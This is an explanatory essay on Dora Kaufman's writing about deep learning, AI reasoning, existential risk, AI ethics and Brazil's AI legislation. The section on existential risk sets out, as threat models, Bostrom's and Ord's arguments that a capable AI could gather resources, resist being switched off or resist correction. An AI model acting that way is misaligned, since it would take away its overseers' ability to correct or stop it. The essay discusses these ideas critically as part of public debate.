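# Dora Kaufman's views on artificial intelligence, its ethics and its regulation in Brazil

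## Who Dora Kaufman is and what she has written

Dora Kaufman is a Brazilian researcher and columnist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. She teaches at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP) and publishes mostly in the business magazine Época Negócios and the business newspaper Valor Econômico. She believes today's AI systems find statistical patterns in data without understanding what they mean. She sees the near-term danger as people handing important decisions to these systems, rather than machines surpassing people. She wants governments to regulate the technology.

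### Career

Kaufman came to AI from communication studies. *Dora Kaufman*, a speaker profile from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, lists a doctorate in digital media from the University of São Paulo (USP), with a period at the Sorbonne in Paris, and two postdoctoral posts. One was at COPPE, the graduate engineering institute of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, and the other was in PUC-SP's graduate programme on intelligence technologies and digital design (TIDD), where she now teaches. A master's project she supervised there became a book, published in 2023 by the Brazilian non-profit Instituto Palavra Aberta. The book's author credits her with any accuracy in the research.

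According to her biographical note in TECCOGS (2018), the TIDD programme's online journal, she was also a visiting researcher and lecturer at New York University's Courant Institute in 2009 and 2010 and at an internet research institute in Berlin in 2015. Davi Geiger, a computer scientist at Courant, has supplied technical explanations that she uses throughout her work. She interviewed him in 2018, and in 2021 she borrowed his definition of AI as machines that carry out functions of the animal brain. He also wrote the afterword to her 2022 book.

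### The main texts

The earliest of her main texts on AI is the issue of TECCOGS she edited for the first half of 2018. She wrote the editorial, a fourteen-page primer on deep learning, the interview with Geiger and one of the seven articles. She said she wanted to give researchers, especially in the social sciences and humanities, enough understanding of the technology to find their way in what she called the "data society". She asked Geiger about much of what she has written about since, including biased systems, legislators who know too little about the technology, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "superintelligence" far beyond human ability.

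The book *A inteligência artificial irá suplantar a inteligência humana?* ("Will artificial intelligence surpass human intelligence?") followed in 2019. In 2025 her answer for existing systems was still no. By June 2019 she was also writing a column for Época Negócios, which she still had seven years later. Her best-known book, *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* ("Demystifying artificial intelligence", 2022), is a selection of those columns.

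In November 2024 Kaufman joined a study mission to Asia on AI in education and the arts, organised by Fundação Itaú, the foundation of the Brazilian bank Itaú. According to the sponsor's letter in *Futuros possíveis* ("Possible futures", 2025), 40 people from 18 institutions made 22 visits in fifteen days, in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hong Kong, Beijing and Seoul. The foundation thanks her and three other academics for helping to run a seminar that met every two days during the trip. It also sponsored *Futuros possíveis*, a special issue of the magazine Stanford Social Innovation Review Brasil that grew out of the trip and includes her essay "Entre utopias, distopias e o que realmente importa" ("Between utopias, dystopias and what really matters").

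Much of that essay is about what counts as AI. Kaufman reviews definitions from textbooks, research institutes and lawmakers and finds that they are very general and rely on the word "intelligence", which has no agreed meaning. She would define AI by the task instead, so that a system is AI when it replaces an action that requires a human decision, whatever technique it uses. By that definition, a bank's simple scoring formula could count as AI just as a neural network does, which may suit a regulator better than an engineer. Her survey has one slip, as the three-part definition she quotes from the European Union's AI Act comes from the 2021 draft. The Act adopted in 2024 has a different definition, close to that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

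In 2026 Kaufman wrote three articles for managers in Valor Econômico, a national business daily. *Barreiras reais para a adoção plena da IA* (2026) ("Real barriers to the full adoption of AI"), published in February, asks why so many company projects never get past the pilot stage. *A IA não está entregando produtividade* (2026) ("AI is not delivering productivity") followed in April, and *Liderança na era da IA* (2026) ("Leadership in the age of AI") in June. In October she spoke to another business audience about AI in art and advertising in *Falas WW #64* (2026), an episode from the marketing trade publication Meio & Mensagem.

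Kaufman writes for business people and sometimes works with them. Her June article is built around a distinction between two kinds of staff training. She tells readers that she and others worked it out at the launch of the Builders Club, the software company Oracle's programme for Brazilian AI start-ups. Such ties are relevant to judging her work, but they have not made her a promoter of AI. She opens the April article with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI has so far failed to raise productivity, and she largely agrees with him.

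### *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial*

The 2022 book, from the Belo Horizonte publisher Autêntica, collects columns that Kaufman wrote between June 2019 and April 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the columns date from just before chatbots came to dominate public discussion of AI. The book's contents page lists 70 columns in twelve parts and a glossary.

| Part | Columns | One of the titles, in translation |
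|---|---|---|
| Foundations and logic of AI | 7 | "Are machines intelligent?" |
| AI and the labour market | 6 | "How to avoid the class of 'unemployables'?" |
| Justice and ethics in AI | 8 | "Can artificial intelligence algorithms be ethical?" |
| AI and the problem of bias | 5 | "Ethics by design in the development of technologies" |
| The data economy and the power of big tech | 8 | "'Platform-State': the power of big tech" |
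| Regulatory initiatives | 6 | "Self-regulation has failed: it is for government to regulate AI" |
| AI and health | 4 | "Internet of bodies: the human body as a technological platform" |
| AI in the fight against covid-19 | 6 | "Artificial intelligence is not intelligent, it is pure statistics" |
| AI and the climate | 3 | "Artificial intelligence is neither intelligent nor artificial" |
| AI and culture | 2 | "Can one make art with artificial intelligence?" |
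| Human-machine interaction | 9 | "Are we addicted to technology or just in transition to the future?" |
| Thinking about the future | 6 | "Overvaluing and demonising artificial intelligence" |

The part on human-machine interaction has the most columns, followed by those on ethics and on the data economy. Kaufman also returns often to surveillance, though the part titles don't show it. Five columns in the parts on ethics and bias deal with facial recognition or surveillance cameras, and a sixth, under covid-19, deals with digital surveillance in the pandemic. Her denial that AI is intelligent also recurs across the parts, and the two columns whose titles state it most bluntly appear under covid-19 and the climate rather than in the opening part on how the technology works.

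The columns in Kaufman's *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* average just under four pages, enough to make one point and explain what prompted it. Her starting points include the documentaries *Coded Bias* and *The Social Dilemma*, a Google guidebook for AI developers, Lina Khan's leadership of the US competition regulator, Orwell's *1984* and a story by E. M. Forster. The short format orients business readers quickly but leaves little space for working through objections. Readers have to go to her journal articles for that.

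Fabio Cozman, a computer scientist and professor of engineering at USP who had contributed an article to her 2018 journal issue, wrote the book's preface. Geiger, also a computer scientist, wrote the afterword.

The book's reviewers work closer to Kaufman's own field. Emir José Suaiden, a retired professor of information science at the University of Brasília, wrote a two-page review, *KAUFMAN, Dora. Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* (Suaiden, 2022), for a journal in that field in August 2022. Anna Luísa Magalhães, a master's student in communication, reviewed the book in *AI, human skills and the "feared" ethics* (Magalhães, 2025), for a journal published by USP. She says it spreads knowledge of AI and debunks exaggerated fears. She highlights its argument for an interdisciplinary approach, in which people from the humanities as well as the exact sciences have to understand the technology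 critically. In her abstract, she names no faults and summarises the book's thesis that AI has no intelligence of its own, only an advanced statistical ability to identify patterns and optimise processes.

### How she explains deep learning

That thesis rests on an account of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks to find statistical patterns in large sets of examples. Kaufman's primer for TECCOGS starts with the problem it solves. An ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer, but people cannot say how they recognise a face, so nobody can write the rules for doing it. A learning program derives them from examples instead.

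In *Inteligência Artificial e os desafios éticos* ("Artificial intelligence and the ethical challenges"), Kaufman (2021) uses the illustration of a system that has to tell whether a tumour on a CT scan is cancerous. The developers first gather many scans of cancerous and non-cancerous tumours as examples and label each scan accordingly.

The network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and the 2018 primer explains how they work. A scan enters the first layer as numbers, one for the brightness of each point. Each unit in the next layer receives numbers from many units before it, weights and combines them, and determines what to pass on. In image recognition, the early layers detect edges and corners, the middle ones shapes, and the last ones the whole object. The network then produces an answer, such as the probability that the tumour is cancerous.

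At first the answers are useless because the weights are arbitrary. During training, the program compares each answer with the label on the scan and shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many scans the answers come close to the labels, and the network can be tried on unlabelled scans. This is usually called supervised learning, because people supply the right answers in advance. Kaufman also calls it "back-propagation", which is slightly inaccurate, because back-propagation is the calculation of how much each weight contributed to the error.

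In the kind of network she describes, the developer chooses the number of layers, and training sets the weights. She says networks usually have 10 to 30 layers, and mentions a Microsoft image-recognition network with 152. She is careful to call the networks "inspired" by the brain and not copies of it, but she says the brain has ten areas of about 140 million neurons each, or 1.4 billion in total, which is far below the common estimate of around 86 billion.

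The trained network makes predictions. Kaufman illustrates this with an example from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Programmers used to ask what features a cat has, whereas a learning system checks whether an image resembles those it has already processed. She adds that the method finds correlations and does not try to identify causes. The tumour network can be right about a scan without containing any information about why tumours grow. Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or video from patterns learned in training, also uses deep learning. A language model's basic training works the same way, except that the model learns to predict the next piece of a text instead of a doctor's label.

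### Four limits

In the 2021 article, Kaufman lists four limits of deep learning, a list she credits to her 2019 work. The technique needs abundant data and powerful hardware, its models are opaque, and its results can be biased.

The tumour example shows the need for data, since somebody has to collect the scans and label them. In the TECCOGS primer, Kaufman also takes an economic point from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, that the company with the most customers gathers the most data, learns the best models from it and so wins still more customers. On computing power, Geiger told her in the same issue that the basic methods of machine learning date from the 1960s to the 1980s but weren't practical until computers became powerful enough. Graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, made work on images about a thousand times faster. A company with enough money can buy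 both data and computing power. A column in Kaufman's 2022 book discusses the energy this uses.

Opacity, also called the black box problem, is harder to solve. It is the difficulty of explaining how a neural network reached a given result. Kaufman traces it to the network's layers. Each layer turns the output of the previous one into something more abstract, and the system itself sets the weights that determine how much each point of the image counts. A radiologist cannot tell from those weights why the network flagged a particular scan. When Kaufman raised this concern with Geiger in 2018, he replied that nobody knows exactly what another person has learned either, and that the remedy in both cases is a well-designed test. He thought machines were the easier case, because software can be copied and does not change unless someone changes it. His answer addresses whether the network is reliable,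 but it does not help a patient who wants to know the grounds for a diagnosis.

Bias is systematic error in a system's results that disadvantages some groups of people. Most accounts attribute it to the data, and Kaufman agrees that a training set may leave out a group or reflect the prejudices of the society that produced it. But she also traces bias to the developers' choice, before any data is collected, of which attributes and variables the model will consider, because that choice determines which data they look for. Labels can also introduce bias, because a network trained on medical scans learns any mistakes doctors made in labeling them. She writes that developers usually notice bias late, when it is already hard to tell where it came from.

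## Why she thinks AI does not reason, and what follows for existential risk

In the title of her 2019 book, Kaufman asks whether AI will surpass human intelligence. A search found no text of the book, so this account relies instead on the journal issue she edited the year before. In her primer in TECCOGS, she says that the field concentrates on programs for specific tasks and that "strong AI", which usually means a machine with the general abilities of a person, was still fiction.

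She was less sure about the future. The same primer says there are strong signs that machines will one day build other intelligent machines without a person deciding how. When she interviewed Geiger for the issue, she told him that surveys gave a high probability of superintelligence this century and asked whether it made sense to invest in an intelligence outside human control. Geiger cited the atomic bomb, which showed that people could use science for destruction but may also have kept powerful countries from fighting each other directly. He preferred to continue the research while looking for ways to control its destructive side.

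Seven years later, Kaufman found such forecasts much less credible. She explains why in her 2025 essay "Entre utopias, distopias e o que realmente importa", written for the magazine issue sponsored by Fundação Itaú.

### Aeroplanes and a misleading name

The essay opens with a 1985 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. Someone asked him whether a machine would ever think like people and be more intelligent than they are. Feynman replied that machines would not think like people, just as aeroplanes do not fly like birds. Kaufman concludes that a machine can be useful without copying us. No carmaker has tried to build a self-driving car by putting a robot in the driver's seat. When AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played moves that no human had ever made.

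She then blames the name "artificial intelligence" for much of the confusion. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that founded the field, first used the term "automata studies". When that attracted little attention, he switched to a name that encouraged anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that are not human. Kaufman says companies facing heavy competition now exploit the ambiguity to keep users engaged. She had already addressed the subject in her 2022 book, in a column called "Anthropomorphism in artificial intelligence: mistakes in the appropriation of human language".

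The aeroplane comparison is a good answer to people who expect machines to become human. But it also weakens her later argument, because an aeroplane flies faster than any bird without flapping its wings. If AlphaGo could beat the champion without thinking as he did, then we can infer little about how capable machines can become from the differences between machine and human thought.

### ChatGPT and human pride

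In "O universo expandido da inteligência artificial" ("The expanded universe of artificial intelligence"), a March 2023 article in the magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*, Kaufman says the technology behind ChatGPT was not revolutionary. She thought the public saw it as revolutionary possibly because the interactive format was new. She had a point about the technique, because ChatGPT ran on an improved version of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had launched in 2020. OpenAI added a friendly chat window and free access. Kaufman still expected ChatGPT to force people to rethink how they work and teach. Two months before the article, she had published a column in *Época Negócios* titled "The limitations of the technological sensation of 2023: ChatGPT".

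Kaufman gave a fuller response in *A inteligência artificial generativa como quarta ferida narcísica do humano* ("Generative AI as humanity's fourth narcissistic wound"), written with Lucia Santaella, a professor of communication at PUC-SP (Santaella and Kaufman, 2024). They warn that ChatGPT's fluent answers lead users to assume they are accurate. They want less enchantment with it because hype makes the real benefits harder to identify. They cite a Montreal debate series whose speakers found ChatGPT lacking in abstraction and reasoning, and unable to absorb new facts without retraining. They also cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 could not handle the question of how many feet fit in a shoe.

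Santaella and Kaufman's main argument is that generative AI is dealing a fourth blow to human self-love, after the three that Sigmund Freud attributed to science. In Freud's account, Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin put humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that we do not fully control our own minds. Santaella and Kaufman count generative AI as the fourth because it can produce language, which had seemed to be uniquely human. They add that people who insist AI is not intelligent rarely say what they mean by intelligence, and are protecting the belief that only humans have it.

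That criticism applies to Kaufman too, since the titles of two columns in her 2022 book deny that AI is intelligent. A two-author paper doesn't show how far each author agrees with every view in it, but the criticism is fair. Whether AI is "intelligent" depends largely on the definition. Her 2025 essay makes the more specific claim that AI does not reason, which is easier to test.

### What correlations leave out

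In the 2025 essay, Kaufman says human reasoning involves searching through options, forming hypotheses, comparing scenarios and understanding causes. She argues that neural networks do none of this because they only find correlations, and that they cannot answer questions that break the rules they learned in training.

Kaufman relies on Judea Pearl, an Israeli-American computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Pearl decided in the late 1980s that the lack of causal reasoning was the main obstacle to human-level AI. Causal reasoning means working out what produces an effect and what would change if something were done differently, so a machine without it cannot answer the question "why?". It includes reasoning about counterfactuals, things that did not happen but could have. In Pearl's account, probabilities describe a static world, and we use causal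 knowledge to work out how they change when somebody intervenes or imagines an alternative.

Kaufman illustrates this with a drug. Data can show that patients who took it recovered faster than those who did not, but not whether the drug was the cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that young patients recover 90% of the time and old patients 50%, with or without the drug, and that doctors give the drug mostly to the young.

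| Invented figures | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 72 of 80 recover | 18 of 20 recover |
| Old patients | 10 of 20 recover | 40 of 80 recover |
| All patients | 82 of 100 recover | 58 of 100 recover |

The drug has no effect. It seems to raise recovery by 24 percentage points only because the people who took it were younger. A statistician would correct for this by calculating the recovery rate each group would have if both had the same mix of ages. Half of the 200 patients are young, so the expected rate is half of 90% plus half of 50%, or 70%, with or without the drug.

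The correction works only because we know that age affects who gets the drug and that the drug cannot affect age. Suppose the numbers stayed the same, but "young" and "old" became "normal blood pressure" and "high blood pressure", measured after treatment, and the treated and untreated patients were alike beforehand. The drug now lowers blood pressure, which helps patients recover, so the 24 points are a real benefit. Correcting for blood pressure would wrongly remove it. Pearl and Kaufman are right that calculation on the table alone cannot decide between the two cases, because their figures are identical.

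### Does it follow that AI does not reason?

Her conclusion needs two more steps, and both are doubtful. The first is that a system trained on correlations can learn nothing about causes. A language model's training text includes reports of clinical trials and many explanations by people who already know that drugs don't change a patient's age. The model can use this knowledge without having discovered it, as most people do when they rely on medical research. A system can also learn about causes from an experiment. If doctors assigned the drug by coin toss, young and old patients would be spread evenly between the groups, apart from chance differences, and the false benefit would disappear.

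The second step is the claim that reasoning requires causal knowledge. But working out a mathematical proof is reasoning, even though the proof does not describe causes. Elsewhere in the essay, Kaufman uses a much broader notion of reasoning. She cites an estimate that people make about 226 decisions a day about food alone, and says every decision involves reasoning. Few of those decisions can involve carefully comparing imagined futures. AlphaGo, her own example of unhuman play, combined neural networks with a search through possible future moves, so it already did some of what she says such systems lack.

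The evidence from 2026 is harder to fit with her claim that AI does not reason. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The model could not have copied the answer from its training data, because nobody had found it in 80 years. Kaufman could reply that this was mathematics, since she says in her essay that AI works inside a "mathworld" and cannot tell which of its patterns mean anything outside it. The disproof does not answer that objection, but it rules out the broader claim that these systems do not reason.

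Experiments are closer to what Pearl had in mind, since whoever designs one has to decide what to change and what the result would reveal. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. It designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. It was 2.3 times as efficient with the experiments' computing power as the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. The result shows that systems built on neural networks can plan interventions and learn from them. However, these were experiments on software, where a researcher can change one thing and soon see the effect. Medicine and business rarely allow that, so a model may not find causes equally well there.

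Her worry about reliability holds up much better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. But the results do show that a model that can do very hard things may still fail unpredictably at easy ones.

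### World models

By February 2026, Kaufman was interested in world models as an alternative to language models. World models are meant to learn how the world works, partly by observing it, much as a child does. Such a system could predict how a situation will develop and test a plan internally before acting. She argues that language models predict words well without understanding the world the words describe. They have no bodily experience of that world and do not adapt flexibly to situations outside their training.

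*Humanity's First Exam* gives her view some support. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text.

World models would not automatically solve the drug problem, however. A system that only watches doctors and patients would see the same misleading 82% and 58%. Children also learn by acting, such as by pushing cups off tables and seeing what happens. A world model would have to act on its surroundings, or learn from the actions of others, to gain the same kind of knowledge. Kaufman moves from causal reasoning to world models without discussing this.

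She has her own doubts about world models, which might fail to predict very unusual events. They would also need common sense, and she asks whose it would be, since cultures, social classes and generations see the world differently. A manager might find the assumptions behind a simulation even harder to examine than those of today's models. She thinks better causal understanding makes explanation and regulation more important.

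### The case against existential risk

Kaufman sees little reason to focus on the possibility that today's AI systems will destroy us, because she thinks they do not understand the world. Her 2025 essay follows Nick Bostrom in defining existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher, similarly writes in *The Precipice* (2020) of threats to humanity's long-term potential, including extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

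Kaufman summarises Bostrom as saying that a superintelligent machine would see people as a threat and eliminate them. In TECCOGS in 2018, Fabio Cozman had described a version without hostility, in which a superintelligence might regard people as a nuisance, like a swarm of mosquitoes, and destroy them to avoid sharing energy. His version is closer to Bostrom's own argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. That argument doesn't require the machine to hate us or think as we do, so Feynman's aeroplane analogy doesn't answer it.

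Kaufman objects first that Bostrom and Ord are describing future systems. They would agree, since their purpose is to prepare for machines that do not yet exist. She also says there is no scientific evidence that AI will reach or surpass human intelligence. She thinks science fiction and fear of an obscure technology make people ready to believe it will. She recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. His prediction failed, which is a good reason to distrust confident claims about when such AI will arrive. But nobody can have direct evidence of an event that has never happened, and requiring it would have ruled out planning for most new dangers. She also quotes Pearl, who says he has no definite conclusion on whether machines will learn to reason about causes,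 and that a machine that could would be AI's best gift to humanity.

Her third objection is to the evidence Ord uses. She says he bases his inclusion of AI on a 2016 survey of researchers who had taken part in two leading conferences, which only 21% of those invited answered. She also says half of the respondents expected human-level AI within 45 years, but this misreads the result. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, combined the individual answers into one forecast, which gave a 50% chance within 45 years (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2018). Kaufman also cites the American researchers' figure of 74 years but omits the Asian researchers' figure of 30.

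She is right that Ord treats the survey with caution. He says it shows what experts find plausible, not when such systems will arrive. But he uses it mainly to show that researchers take the prospect seriously. His separate argument for the danger is that nobody knows how to give a very capable system the right goals, and that a system with the wrong ones would have reason to resist correction. The survey's response rate doesn't affect that argument.

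Later surveys have the same weakness. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they had contacted. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. A forecast that moves so far in a year is a poor guide to dates, as Kaufman says, and an equally poor reason to be confident that such machines are far away.

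### Delegating decisions

Kaufman thinks the present danger is that people wrongly believe AI has surpassed them, and so hand it critical decisions without thinking. She wants AI to be a partner to human experts, not a replacement. In February 2026, she gave the example of a doctor who, being responsible for the patient, cannot accept an AI system's recommendation without understanding the reasoning behind it.

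This is her most useful argument about risk, because it does not depend on how far AI will advance. A busy professional could miss a gap like the one between 97% on one try and 86% on repeated tries. But people may also delegate decisions because a system really is better than they are, and they would then lose control without making the mistake she warns of. Cozman made a related point in 2018. He thought catastrophes caused by superintelligence were closer to thought experiments than to real possibilities, but that if one ever came, subtler harms would very probably come first, including automatic decisions that nobody understands. The danger Kaufman describes could therefore be an early stage of the one Bostrom describes.

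Two public letters in 2023 made existential risk a mainstream subject. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In Brazil, specialists interviewed by Romani (2023) for the newspaper O Estado de S. Paulo doubted that the letter would have much effect. One pointed out that nobody had paused the development of nuclear weapons, and another could not imagine China stopping. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models choose each next word without understanding the context, replied that attention should go to the harms AI was already doing.

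The second letter, in May, was a single sentence. El País's *Os principais criadores da IA alertam para o perigo de extinção* (2023) ("The main creators of AI warn of the danger of extinction") reported that 350 executives, researchers and engineers said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among them. Searches found nothing by Kaufman on either letter. Her doubts about existential risk do not show whether she would have supported a pause, since people could also want one for other reasons.

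A more recent letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), is closer to her own concerns. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories work in the industry she accuses of exploiting hype, and they were asking for the means to slow it down, though their signatures are not the scientific evidence she asks for. They were also worried about the decision to delegate the work of building AI to AI itself. Kaufman had seen strong signs of that in 2018, when she wrote that machines would one day build other intelligent machines.

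## From ethical principles to Brazilian law

In her 2021 article on AI ethics, Kaufman argues that lists of ethical principles do little. Such lists are the usual proposal for keeping in check AI systems that make decisions without understanding the world. By April 2022, she was advising the Brazilian Senate on an AI law.

### Principles that nobody can apply

Kaufman traces the ethical principles for AI to a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference, where participants debated the 23 now known as the Asilomar principles. Research institutes, governments and international bodies later published similar lists. Kaufman says the principles are too abstract to guide a developer. People in different places also understand justice and dignity differently, and she says nobody knows how to translate such ideas into mathematics, as a program would require.

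Her last claim is not quite right. Researchers have many mathematical definitions of fairness, but they conflict. Suppose a bank's system decides on loans for two groups of 100 people.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay a loan | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Good payers approved | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Bad payers approved | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Approved loans repaid | 40 of 50 | 16 of 32 |

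Good payers in both groups have an 80% chance of approval, which seems fair, but 80% of approved borrowers in group A repay, against only 50% in group B. The bank could be stricter with group B until loans to both groups were equally safe, but it would then probably reject more of group B's good payers. The calculation shows the effects of each choice, but not which one is just. So Kaufman is right that a programmer can't work out what to do from a principle of justice alone, even though the mathematics exists.

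She adds that a system may satisfy the principles at launch but stop doing so once it learns from new data. The harm also depends on the use. A bad recommendation does far less harm on a streaming service than in health, surveillance or education.

### Where bias comes from

In her article, Kaufman attributes bias to data that nobody collected, as well as to developers' choices, skewed data and wrong labels. Citing the writer Caroline Criado Perez, she notes that in late March 2020 only six of the twenty countries worst hit by covid-19 published separate figures for men and women. In England, women are 50% more likely than men to be misdiagnosed after a heart attack, because most participants in heart failure studies have been men. A network trained on those studies would treat men's symptoms as the norm.

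Her main evidence on bias is a 2019 test of face recognition by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). She reports that it covered 200 algorithms from almost 100 developers (NIST counted 189 from 99) and more than 18 million images of over eight million people. Most of the algorithms performed differently depending on a person's ethnicity, age or sex. In some cases they misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

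That figure is a ratio for the worst cases, so it does not show how often errors happen. If a system wrongly matched one white man in 100,000, a hundredfold difference would mean one error in 1,000 for the other group. That may be tolerable for unlocking a phone, but it is dangerous when police search a large database. NIST also found that some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests the training data were at least partly responsible.

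### Audits, training and explanations

Kaufman considers three remedies and finds a weakness in each. The first is an audit by specialists. The French mathematician and politician Cédric Villani proposed it in a report for his government, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi supports it. Auditors would examine a system's code and the effects of its results, tell users why the system made a decision and how to contest it, and establish who is responsible.

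Kaufman replies that developers retrain these systems on new data, so an audit would have to be continuous. Regulators can supervise medicines because a few companies make them, whereas AI has many developers, who work fast. Trade secrecy protects most algorithms, and regulators generally lack the expertise to examine them. These are good reasons to doubt a single certificate issued at launch, but they don't rule out repeated tests of results. NIST had tested products from almost 100 developers.

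Villani also wants engineers to study ethics so that they consider social effects while designing a system, an approach usually called ethics by design. Kaufman welcomes the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's 2019 effort to bring its computing and humanities courses closer together. But she expects such changes to take a long time, because universities have been dividing knowledge into specialities since the nineteenth century.

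The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues from the point of view of the person affected. A patient expects a doctor to be able to give reasons for a treatment, so a doctor who uses AI must be able to give them too. Coeckelbergh thinks the law could require this, as European data protection law does for the use of personal data. Kaufman finds the demand legitimate but thinks the technology makes it impossible to meet. She says that asking a human to explain doesn't help, because the network's workings are beyond human understanding.

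Her objection is right about fully explaining the network, but people often need less than that. A bank can rerun its model with one fact changed and tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been 10% higher. This doesn't show how the network works and may not reveal discrimination, but it gives the applicant something to check or dispute.

Kaufman concludes that AI's predictions should inform human decisions without determining them, and that a person must always be responsible. She also thinks well-supervised systems could lead to fairer decisions than people make alone. But human oversight means that a person can check, correct and answer for what a system recommends or does. If the network is as opaque as she says, a doctor who disagrees with it can rely on little beyond their own judgement and the system's record.

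### From self-regulation to the state

A column in Kaufman's 2022 book is titled "Self-regulation has failed: it is for government to regulate AI". Her 2021 article already gave reasons to distrust companies' promises. She wrote that large technology companies were adopting ethical values to protect their reputations, and cited Google's 2019 guidebook for its developers as an example. If principles are too vague to apply, a company can endorse them without changing much.

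Brazil's first major AI bill, PL 21/2020, had the same weakness. It set out general principles, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it under an urgent procedure and sent it to the Senate. Kaufman had criticised the bill at a Chamber hearing and saw no justification for the urgency. The Senate then asked a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement. She spoke to the commission on 28 April 2022, at a hearing recorded in Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas responsável por subsidiar elaboração de substitutivo sobre inteligência artificial* (2022) ("Commission of jurists responsible for supporting the drafting of a substitute bill on artificial intelligence").

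Paulo Rená, a researcher at the internet institute Iris, told the same panel that PL 21/2020 was little more than a rule for making future rules. It did not clearly assign responsibility, required no impact assessments and had no means of enforcement. Caroline Tauk, a federal judge who had helped write the original bill, defended the general approach. She said ten or fifteen articles could not regulate so many different systems, and that each sector's authorities should write the detailed rules.

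### What she told the jurists

Kaufman agreed with Tauk about the role of sector regulators. She argued that a regulator needs to understand both AI and the field that uses it, and that a health regulator already knows health. Her seven other suggestions included covering government as well as business, since Brazil's public sector was a heavy user of AI, and concentrating on high-risk uses and sensitive areas such as education and health. She also said that people harmed by a decision should have a way to appeal, and that the law should stay flexible and fit international practice.

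She wanted the law to distinguish between a system's developer, its supplier, the organisation that uses it and the final user. In Brazil, she said, the supplier is often a start-up that adapts someone else's system and sells it to a school, clinic or bank. A clinic whose system harms a patient may never have dealt with the people who trained it.

She thought Brazil should reconsider its traditional liability rules and offered a 2020 European Parliament resolution as a reference. The resolution recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, so that a victim would not have to prove fault. For other systems, it would presume fault, and the company would have to show that it had acted properly.

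Her remaining suggestion was to audit only the variables developers choose and the databases, which people can examine. She said these, rather than opacity, had caused the problems in the most harmful systems. The four or five main databases from 2009 to 2019 had turned out to be surprisingly biased, but researchers and civil society groups audited them only after a decade of use.

This is more practical than her position a year earlier, but even if a bank removes race from the variables, the network may still infer it from postcodes and spending. To detect that, an auditor has to compare results for different groups, which also does not require understanding the network.

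### Can benefits make up for opacity?

Kaufman also told the commission that nobody can fully justify a deep learning system's result, and that the system's legitimacy comes much more from its benefits to society. Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, objected that fundamental rights should not be traded for benefits. She said the law should not allow a system that affects people's access to credit or services if it cannot respect those rights.

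Kaufman replied that the alternative to automated decisions is human ones, which are also biased. Edson Prestes, who had helped to write UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, said one difference is that you can ask a person, but not a system, why they refused someone credit. He described a technical standard with transparency levels from zero to five, which would let a regulator bar the less transparent systems from critical uses.

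Both replies have some merit. Comparing a system with people is the right way to test whether it improves on current practice, since a biased algorithm may still be less biased than the officials it replaces. But this comparison does not answer Aranha's point, because a person wrongly refused a loan gains nothing from the system doing better on average. Prestes overstates how much we can learn by questioning people, who may hide their reasons or not know them.

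Kaufman makes that last point herself in her 2025 essay for the Fundação Itaú issue. She distinguishes the choices people make at every step in producing a system, which they can explain, from the network's correlations, which are harder to explain. A law can therefore require a record of who chose the data and why, even where it can't require a full explanation of one result.

### PL 2338/2023

The jurists' draft became PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. The bill ties duties to levels of risk and gives rights to affected people. Kaufman discussed it at the hearing of 31 October 2023, recorded in Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) ("Temporary internal committee on artificial intelligence in Brazil"). She called it the best AI bill in Congress and the others ineffective, but said it was not ready to become law. She referred the senators to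 her 11 August article in Valor Econômico for her detailed criticisms.

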